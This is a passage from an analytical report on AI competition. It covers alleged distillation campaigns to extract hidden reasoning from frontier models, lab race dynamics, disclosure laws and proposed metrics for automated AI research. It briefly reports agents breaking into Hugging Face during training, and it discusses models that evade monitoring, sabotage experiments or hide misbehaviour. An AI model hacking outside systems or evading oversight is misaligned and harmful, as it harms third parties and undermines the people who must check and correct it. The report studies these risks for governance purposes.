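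On 30 September OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of a campaign in July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days. These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but the prompts were meant to extract hidden reasoning, and s1 needed only 1,000 training examples.

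### What outsiders can check

Somebody has probably been collecting outputs on a large scale, since companies can see their own traffic and several American developers describe similar campaigns. It is harder to establish who is responsible. Anthropic says it traced accounts through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says the timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's product plans. Anthropic has publicly described this evidence but has not published the underlying records. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot, and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons.

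The NSA, CISA and FBI have backed the accusations. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused. But its dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of those models existed, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the stated period would still be wrong. The models they say Moonshot distilled also include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence.

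The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials accused Moonshot over K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in June, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use it. That was long enough for some post-training, but too short for Fable 5 to have contributed much to K3's pretraining.

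Independent researchers have found behaviour in models from Moonshot and Zhipu that may indicate distillation. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told The Stack that the behaviour was consistent with distillation but that "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior". Such behaviour is weak evidence because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, so a model can learn to sound like them even if its developer never prompted them.

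The evidence is weakest on how much distillation has helped. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company benefited. Anthropic says, for example, that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean outputs it had already collected. DeepSeek hasn't released the data and environments behind V4.1-Flash, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude supplied any of them. But DeepSeek invented GRPO, so distillation can't fully explain its success.

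### What the accused have said

None of the accused companies is known to have admitted training on American models' outputs without permission. DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

DeepSeek had given a partial answer in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately put synthetic data into the pretraining of R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This admits only indirect exposure. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood said R1 was the product of a distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek had described using external data. That description isn't an admission of distillation either, because external data can come from anywhere.

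Alibaba had not responded to Anthropic's June accusation when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered it. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

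### Defences and who pays for them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. These terms do little to stop a company already using false identities, but they constrain people who follow the rules. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can recover hidden reasoning, tested only open-weight models because of these restrictions. An honest customer may also struggle to tell what counts as competing. For example, a hospital that trains a small model on Claude's summaries of medical notes would then need Claude less, even though it isn't trying to replace Claude.

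Developers also hide the chain of thought or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the full reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. When OpenAI first hid o1's reasoning in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason.

Developers generally charge customers for hidden reasoning as output. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer pays for 4,500 tokens and may see only the answer and a summary of the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for users to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file, and it deprives outside safety researchers of evidence about whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from editing the messages that come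 before Claude's reasoning, which may inconvenience programmers who shorten long conversations to save money.

Account checks can flag innocent people. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its software flags 95% of the fraudulent ones and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 9,975 legitimate ones, so about 30% of the flagged accounts would be legitimate. Anthropic may ask users it suspects to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. An honest user can usually pass such a check, but has to give up some privacy to do so.

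The US agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This seems more troubling, because a legitimate customer flagged by mistake might get worse code or advice without knowing it, and would have no reason to appeal.

Developers also share information about suspicious accounts, which helps when a reseller banned by one moves to another. OpenAI has shared details of the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum. But if one company flags a customer by mistake, that customer might lose access to several models at once. These measures also don't stop a developer from buying old conversations from a third party. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to prevent than direct attacks.

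### Whether it is unfair

The accusers complain that they pay for the research while a rival gets much of the result for a fraction of the cost. They also argue that distillation is a security risk. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, and that in its own research such models gained dangerous abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about weapons or hacking. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one way for Chinese developers to make up for a shortage of computing power caused by export controls. Anthropic favours those controls and presents its findings as support for them, so it has a political as well as a commercial interest in the argument.

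The obvious reply to developers who accuse competitors of training on their models' outputs is that they built those models from other people's work, mostly without asking. Authors, newspapers and artists have likewise complained that a company used their work to build something that competes with them. It is hard to see why developers should be free to learn from a novelist's book but not from a chatbot's answer.

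A developer can try to defend both positions by arguing that anyone may learn from text they obtained honestly, but nobody may use stolen credit cards and fake identities to get it. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't clear the accusers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Reddit sued Anthropic the same month, alleging that it had collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, which Anthropic disputes. The distinction also doesn't support contract terms that forbid an honest, paying customer from training a competing model.

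I therefore think the accusers' strongest complaints are about fraud and the alleged exposure of customers' private data. Their weakest is the claim that they own their models' answers.

### Law and government action

American copyright law offers developers little help, because it protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it.

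A breach-of-contract claim is more natural, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say the campaigns broke their terms. But a developer would have to show who agreed to the terms, which is difficult when the account belongs to a reseller using a false name. It would then have to enforce a judgment in China. Copyright law may also override some terms. In 2024 a California judge dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that had copied public posts, partly because X was trying to use a contract to control posts whose copyright it didn't own.

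Whether trade secret law applies depends on what the rival took. American law allows reverse engineering but forbids getting secrets by misrepresentation. Ordinary answers sold to the public are hardly secret. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify because the developer has taken steps to protect it, so hiding the chain of thought may protect a developer legally as well as technically. No court appears to have settled whether distillation can violate trade secret law. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a different kind of case, in which prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with Chinese companies.

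The US government has so far mostly issued warnings. Lawfare called Kratsios's April memo "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry Chinese developers. The September advisory recommends defences to American companies but imposes no penalty on the companies it names. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

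## How competition affects pace, secrecy and caution

A developer that automates its research gains a growing lead only if its rivals can't copy the results as fast as it produces them.

### Can a leader pull away?

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower, and agents then double the leader's pace. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, with the follower's initial position as zero.

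| Months since the speed-up | Leader | Follower that copies nothing | Gap | Follower that copies after four months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

If the follower keeps the old pace and copies nothing, it is ten months of old-pace progress behind after six months, and the gap keeps growing. If it can always copy what the leader had four months earlier, the gap stops at eight, because

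gap = leader's pace × copying delay

The leader can therefore widen the gap by getting faster or by making its methods harder to copy. If it also stretched the copying delay to seven months, its lead would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace. The gap would grow even with a fixed delay if the leader's pace kept rising, which depends on whether progress compounds.

The follower that copies is still only four months behind, but a four-month lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. When the length of task that models could complete doubled every seven months, a model four months behind the best one could complete tasks about 67% as long. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026, it could complete tasks 46% as long, or about 12.5 hours when the leader's time horizon is 27 hours.

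The model assumes that only the leader speeds up. If agents also doubled the follower's pace, the gap would stay at four months of progress at the old pace, even without copying.

### How long copying takes

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months on average, a figure Mozilla cites. The gap looks smaller on one test of AI research skill. When agents had a large budget to train small models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came within two points of Claude Opus 4.8. However, Clark notes that nobody ran Claude Fable 5 on that version of the test, and on the standard version Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by almost eight points. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

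Reasoning models spread at about the same speed. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Others followed:

| Developer | First reasoning model | Time after o1's preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 weeks |

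DeepSeek's full R1, released with its weights and a paper, took 19 weeks. But a developer can release such a model without getting the full benefit of the method. If nostalgebraist is right about why Anthropic sped up in late 2025, Anthropic got the main benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

Some companies take longer to release models despite having plenty of money. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported in March 2026 that Meta had delayed its next model because it did worse in internal tests than Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. Meta executives had reportedly discussed paying to use Gemini in the meantime.

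Leaders can also fall behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI then wound down side projects, including its video app and web browser, and moved resources to its coding agent. These changes suggest that OpenAI did not have a permanent lead.

### How methods spread

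The spread of methods between developers is easiest to trace through published papers and code. DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024, and developers around the world now use it or a variant of it.

People carry knowledge between companies too. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Shengjia Zhao helped create ChatGPT and is now chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Contracts can stop departing employees from taking documents, but the employees still remember which experiments failed. But this knowledge isn't always enough for a company to catch up quickly. Meta hired Zhao in the summer of 2025 and was still behind the following March.

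Suppliers often work for several competing developers. Scale AI, which organises people to write and grade training data, had Google, Meta and xAI as customers. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link, including some that Google had marked confidential. No rival is known to have used the documents. The same month, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using the company.

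Competitors can learn what is worth building from a product without training on its outputs. Claude Code showed that programmers would pay for an agent that works in their own files, and OpenAI spent much of the following year trying to catch up with it.

In the best-documented case of alleged theft, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024. The charges concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres. No developer is publicly known to have stolen a rival's complete training recipe and built a competitive model from it, though neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce it.

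Two developers may also find the same method independently, which looks like copying to outsiders. DeepSeek already had GRPO when OpenAI announced o1, so the ten-week delay partly reflects parallel work.

### What 25 researchers expected

All these channels are weaker if a developer never releases its best model. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether that would happen. They recruited through papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, inviting 182 people and interviewing 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

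Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify other risks, and 17 worried that institutions would fail to keep up.

Interviewees disagreed about how far the process would go. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, but only two people clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

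The sample isn't representative. Only one in seven of the people invited took part, and those who already thought the subject was important were probably more likely to accept. One author did most of the analysis alone, and Claude sorted the interviews into categories for the charts. The differences between groups are therefore suggestive at best.

Some of these expectations can now be compared with evidence. One researcher thought agents would reach 40-hour tasks once the length of tasks they can complete had doubled about five more times, which implies a starting point of 1.25 hours. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is 4.4 doublings above that, although METR measured it on newer tasks. Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 fit that expectation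 well, since they did all the engineering but showed poor judgement.

### Keeping the best model inside

Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about models that can do AI research, half expected developers to keep them internal. Four expected public release, and six expected a mixture or differences between companies. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for people who expected such models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.)

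The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling a research agent speeds up competitors. In the model above, selling the agent would enable the follower to double its pace. Ten people mentioned that chips are scarce, and a chip serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

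OpenAI's internal use of its models is already expensive. By the company's own figures, a tenth of its researchers each use at least $7,000 worth a day at the prices customers pay, a rate that comes to about $1.75 million per person over 250 working days. If OpenAI could have sold all of that capacity, it is giving up a lot of revenue to supply them.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes a possible "incentive flip", when using a model internally becomes worth more than selling it. But internal use partly depends on sales, which pay for chips. Ten interviewees expected financial pressure to release models, and one said that developers have to show investors growing revenue to raise the billions of dollars they need every year. Some investors also care less about having the best model. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues in *OpenAI's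 ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) that the company's main advantage is now the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. A company could lose such an advantage if it kept its best model to itself for long.

Developers have so far mostly released their models while keeping early access or some capabilities to themselves. OpenAI was training and testing Astra internally by July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the public but deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. One interviewee predicted something close to this, that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the strongest model for themselves. That hasn't fully happened, but the public may already be getting less help with AI research than the developers' own staff.

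Seven people thought a government might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, but Field reports that the American government has since temporarily suspended access to Claude Mythos, which kept a powerful model from customers.

### "Racing to Ruin"

Rivalry also affects how much risk a developer will take. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each improving its technology at a constant speed until it chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Continued development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms stop, because the model assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it.

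A firm compares the rate at which further development would raise its profits with the disaster rate. As long as the profit growth rate is higher, the firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the disaster rate is higher, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

In one of their examples, a firm's own development raises its profit by about 65% a year, its rival's development lowers it by about 22% a year, and the chance of disaster is about 63% in each year of racing. Future profits are discounted at 10% a year. Their formulas then give these values to a firm, in years' worth of current profit:

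| | Rival stops | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Firm never stops | 1.7 | 1.2 |

For an AI developer, racing is the better choice only against a rival that never stops, so a firm that trusts its rival to stop has no reason to cheat. News reports, including Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

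If further development doubled its profits every year, a firm that cared only about profit would keep going until the chance of disaster reached 50% a year. Most people would want it to stop at a much lower risk.

When firms distrust each other, more transparency can do harm before it helps. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, both firms may stop together, though both may also race. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, rational firms race until disaster, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

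A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk now depends on how far the technology is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is in a middle range, they can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if the other cheats, but only if each sees the other's progress soon enough. If firms reveal a model only when they release it, a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before its rival can respond. Keeping the best model internal therefore makes it harder to agree on a slower pace, even if neither firm intends to cheat.

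Both papers assume that the firms know the risk and agree about it. Real developers don't, and a company that thinks the danger is small will behave much like one that never stops. The models also include only two firms, although the argument that firms will stop in time if they can see each other perfectly holds for more than two as well.

### Offers to slow down

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

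Anthropic made its position more precise in June, saying it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to cover several well-resourced developers in more than one country, and specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be harder to verify than with nuclear missiles, because a training run uses general-purpose equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The commitment barely constrains Anthropic for now, since nobody can yet do this verification, but it sets conditions that others could try to meet.

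On 28 July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder points out that the statement asks for the ability to slow or stop development, not for a pause. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300, though the signatories disagree about much else. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

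In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

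The main objection to slowing down, which Anthropic shares, is that it could help the least careful developers catch up. The copying model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the leader is eight months of old-pace progress ahead when it pauses. The follower can keep copying the leader's last four months of work, so it draws level after four months. It then has nothing left to copy and returns to its own pace. After a six-month pause, it would be two months ahead. A company that paused briefly on its own would therefore lose much of its lead but not necessarily fall behind, while a long pause would put a rival in front. A long pause would also slow the frontier as a whole, because a follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader does.

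Some argue that China would take the lead if American developers slowed down alone. Critics also suspect that rules limiting the pace of development would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. That suspicion is reasonable, since a company that expects to lose its lead gains from any rule that keeps the current ranking in place. It applies less to a developer that slows down by itself.

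### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI slowed down unilaterally in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that its models used to run code during training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, and that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored.

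On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

These percentages show how large each group was. Let A be the original allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to all others. Then

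0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A

so B is about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. The total itself fell by only about 2%.

The data cover one company, one week and only some of its reinforcement learning, and other changes could have contributed. But OpenAI's researchers said they had found other uses for the chips, so substitution is the likely explanation. By contrast, the July measures covered much more of the company's training and sharply reduced the compute used for reinforcement learning.

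Moving chips to weaker models probably reduced the immediate danger, since those models were less able to break into other systems. It may have done much less to slow progress, because researchers can test a training method on an older model and later apply it to a newer one. An agreement that restricted only the most capable models could have the same weakness, unless it also limited how developers use the chips it frees up.

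## Disclosure duties and proposals

Any agreement about how developers use their chips would depend on someone outside the company being able to observe that use. California and the EU already require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of their most powerful models. Both sets of rules cover internal use to some extent, but neither requires developers to quantify how much of their research AI does.

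### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Chan and colleagues point out that this includes the risk of a model getting around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries aren't public.

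SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If agents doubled the pace of a developer's research without raising this risk, the developer could comply with the law without disclosing the speedup. Developers also have some discretion over which internal uses count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

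New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state revised it to follow SB 53 closely, so it has much the same gap. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing it is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risk. Signatories must also describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models, in a confidential report to the EU's AI Office. But the description can be vague, and the report is due only when the model goes on sale in Europe. By then the model may have spent months helping to build its successor. CSET adds that the AI Act may not cover a model used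 internally outside the EU at all.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, identifies two weaknesses in laws of this kind. The laws don't say what a good safety plan should contain, and they don't assign anyone to check that a company follows its plan. The essay treats the first weakness as debatable, because nobody yet knows what the best safeguards are. The second seems more serious. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but it first has to learn of it, perhaps from one of the employees SB 53 protects when they report dangers.

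No federal law fills these gaps. OpenAI says that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and members of Congress have made several proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, none of which had become law by 4 December:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator and evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
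- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A model can do a lot of AI research before anyone decides to release it.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators in the building would have the best chance of seeing how a company uses its agents, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

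A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI outright. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### The developers' own thresholds

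Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised extra precautions once AI speeds up their research enough. The table gives the thresholds as of March 2026, when Chan and colleagues compared them, and adds some detail from the companies' frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | "High": like giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could significantly accelerate AI development; a higher level covers full automation |
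| What follows | A published case that the remaining risk is acceptable | "High": tighter security. "Critical": no further development until adequate safeguards exist | Strong security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Reached? | Disputed | No answer in its September 2026 report | Not by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

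Each company judges whether it has reached its own threshold, and the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, refers to the pace of 2018–2024, while METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in METR's period was already 1.2 times as fast as in Anthropic's, the current pace would be 2.4 times that of 2018–2024. But METR's estimate drops below two if only the acceleration caused by AI counts. Anthropic and METR have already interpreted the evidence differently.

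OpenAI's position is also hard to determine. If every researcher there now has the automated research intern it announced in September, that sounds close to the "High" threshold. But OpenAI's agents needed a person to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, and a mid-career engineer wouldn't normally need help with most tasks of that length. OpenAI could have settled the matter by stating in its September report whether it had reached the threshold.

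The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate three-tier scale for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it works about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. A model that did expert-level research but couldn't evade monitoring would fit neither of the first two tiers. OpenAI says these tiers are still exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

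That result may no longer hold for Google DeepMind's newest models, because the company's agents have begun to plan and evaluate experiments since Gemini 3 Pro came out.

### What to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does, and some track how fast AI is improving. Others track what they call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

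Automation with agents produces more work for people to check, but the agents also leave detailed logs and can help with the checking.

A developer could calculate some of the metrics, such as the share of research spending that goes on compute, from its existing accounts. Others, such as the number of times an agent tried to sabotage an experiment or hide its misbehaviour, would require new monitoring. Three of the metrics show how useful such figures could be, and how easily they could mislead.

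**Compute distribution.** The developer reports how much compute goes to pretraining, post-training, experiments, agents for its own staff, customers and other uses. If more goes to its own agents, they are probably doing more of the research. Suppose the developer uses 10 units of compute on internal agents and 30 on customers. Over the next year, its agents do three times as much work, but models come to need only a third as much compute for the same work. Internal use stays at 10 units, so that figure alone doesn't show the extra work. Serving the same customers now takes only 10 units, so the internal share of the two rises from 25% to 50%. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal use with customer use because it helps to separate automation from the company's general growth. But both figures would also be 10 if models needed as much compute as before, the agents did no extra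 work and two-thirds of the customers' business had gone to a rival.

**Researcher time.** Software on researchers' computers sorts their activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing what agents produce. A shift from coding to reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. The hours spent reviewing also help show how much oversight people exercise, but they need to be compared with the agents' output. If researchers go from four hours of review a week to eight while the agents produce eight times as much, each piece of work gets a quarter of the attention it used to. The software also can't distinguish careful review from inattentive review, and it misses work done away from the computer, such as solving a problem on a walk. Employees might reasonably object to being monitored all day.

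OpenAI's follow-up to its September report, published in November 2026, covers how its researchers spend their time and how its spending on agents compares with its labour costs. These measures are close to two of the proposed metrics, which suggests that developers can collect such data without much difficulty.

**High-stakes decisions.** Whenever the developer launches a large training run, divides compute among teams or releases a model, the people responsible fill in a short survey. They record whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, and how they checked its work. This metric comes closest to showing who is in charge. But if AI analysed the data for all 20 of a year's big decisions and people adopted its recommendation in two, the company could truthfully report AI involvement in either 100% or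 10% of them. The 10% figure would be less reassuring if AI had also drawn up the shortlists, since people can't choose an option they never see. Staff may also play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the metrics together. If AI takes part in more big decisions and a larger share of its work has defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

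Even good metrics of automation may give little warning of a large speed-up. If agents do 95% of the work instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20 times. Raising the agents' share by only four percentage points, to 99%, raises the limit to 100 times.

More data may not settle the argument about runaway progress. At CSET's workshop, experts who expected rapid progress and experts who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. For instance, if agents automate more tasks, the first group expects the remaining tasks to follow, while the second replies that the automated tasks were the easy ones.

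### The case for mandatory tracking

CSET found in January 2026 that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" for evidence about automated AI research. It said the releases are patchy because companies have little incentive to collect the information, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may choose what to share with investors in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more since then, but they still choose what to measure and when to stop.

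Figures that developers disclose voluntarily already influence the advice governments receive. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing that urges heads of government to prepare, cites Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's September report as evidence of rapid automation. It describes OpenAI's systems as "routinely" completing tasks that would take staff days. That claim is stronger than OpenAI's evidence supports, given how often people had to step in on much shorter tasks.

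In its November 2026 primer, AISI considers what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of the use of AI in AI development. It warns that research could speed up so much that people no longer have time to measure what new models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It also notes that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next.

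OpenAI wants the law to require developers, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes that developers publish reports, with trade secrets removed, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation.

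The plan covers internal use better than a pre-release test could, because it includes regular outside assessments of powerful models that a company uses only internally. It would also benefit OpenAI by replacing state laws on the same risks with a single federal law. None of the three bills that Transformer compared would override stronger state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan reads like a list of obligations but is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. OpenAI does acknowledge that CAISI would need staff, money and secure computers before it could take on most of this work.

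### Who should see the figures

Trade secrecy is a weak objection to disclosing broad figures. Anthropic voluntarily published its 26% figure and OpenAI its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, so they evidently didn't expect rivals to gain much. The objection is much stronger for a breakdown of compute, from which competitors could learn how many chips a company has and what it is prioritizing. Chan and colleagues also rate the survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive.

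CSET suggests a two-tier system in which companies give that kind of detail to a government in confidence and publish only general trends. The public would then have to trust the government to notice a problem and act on it. A government file with every developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for spies. Regulators can often do with less detail. A regulator may need to know that agents can't change production code without human approval, but it doesn't need a list of every system the agents can reach, which would help an attacker.

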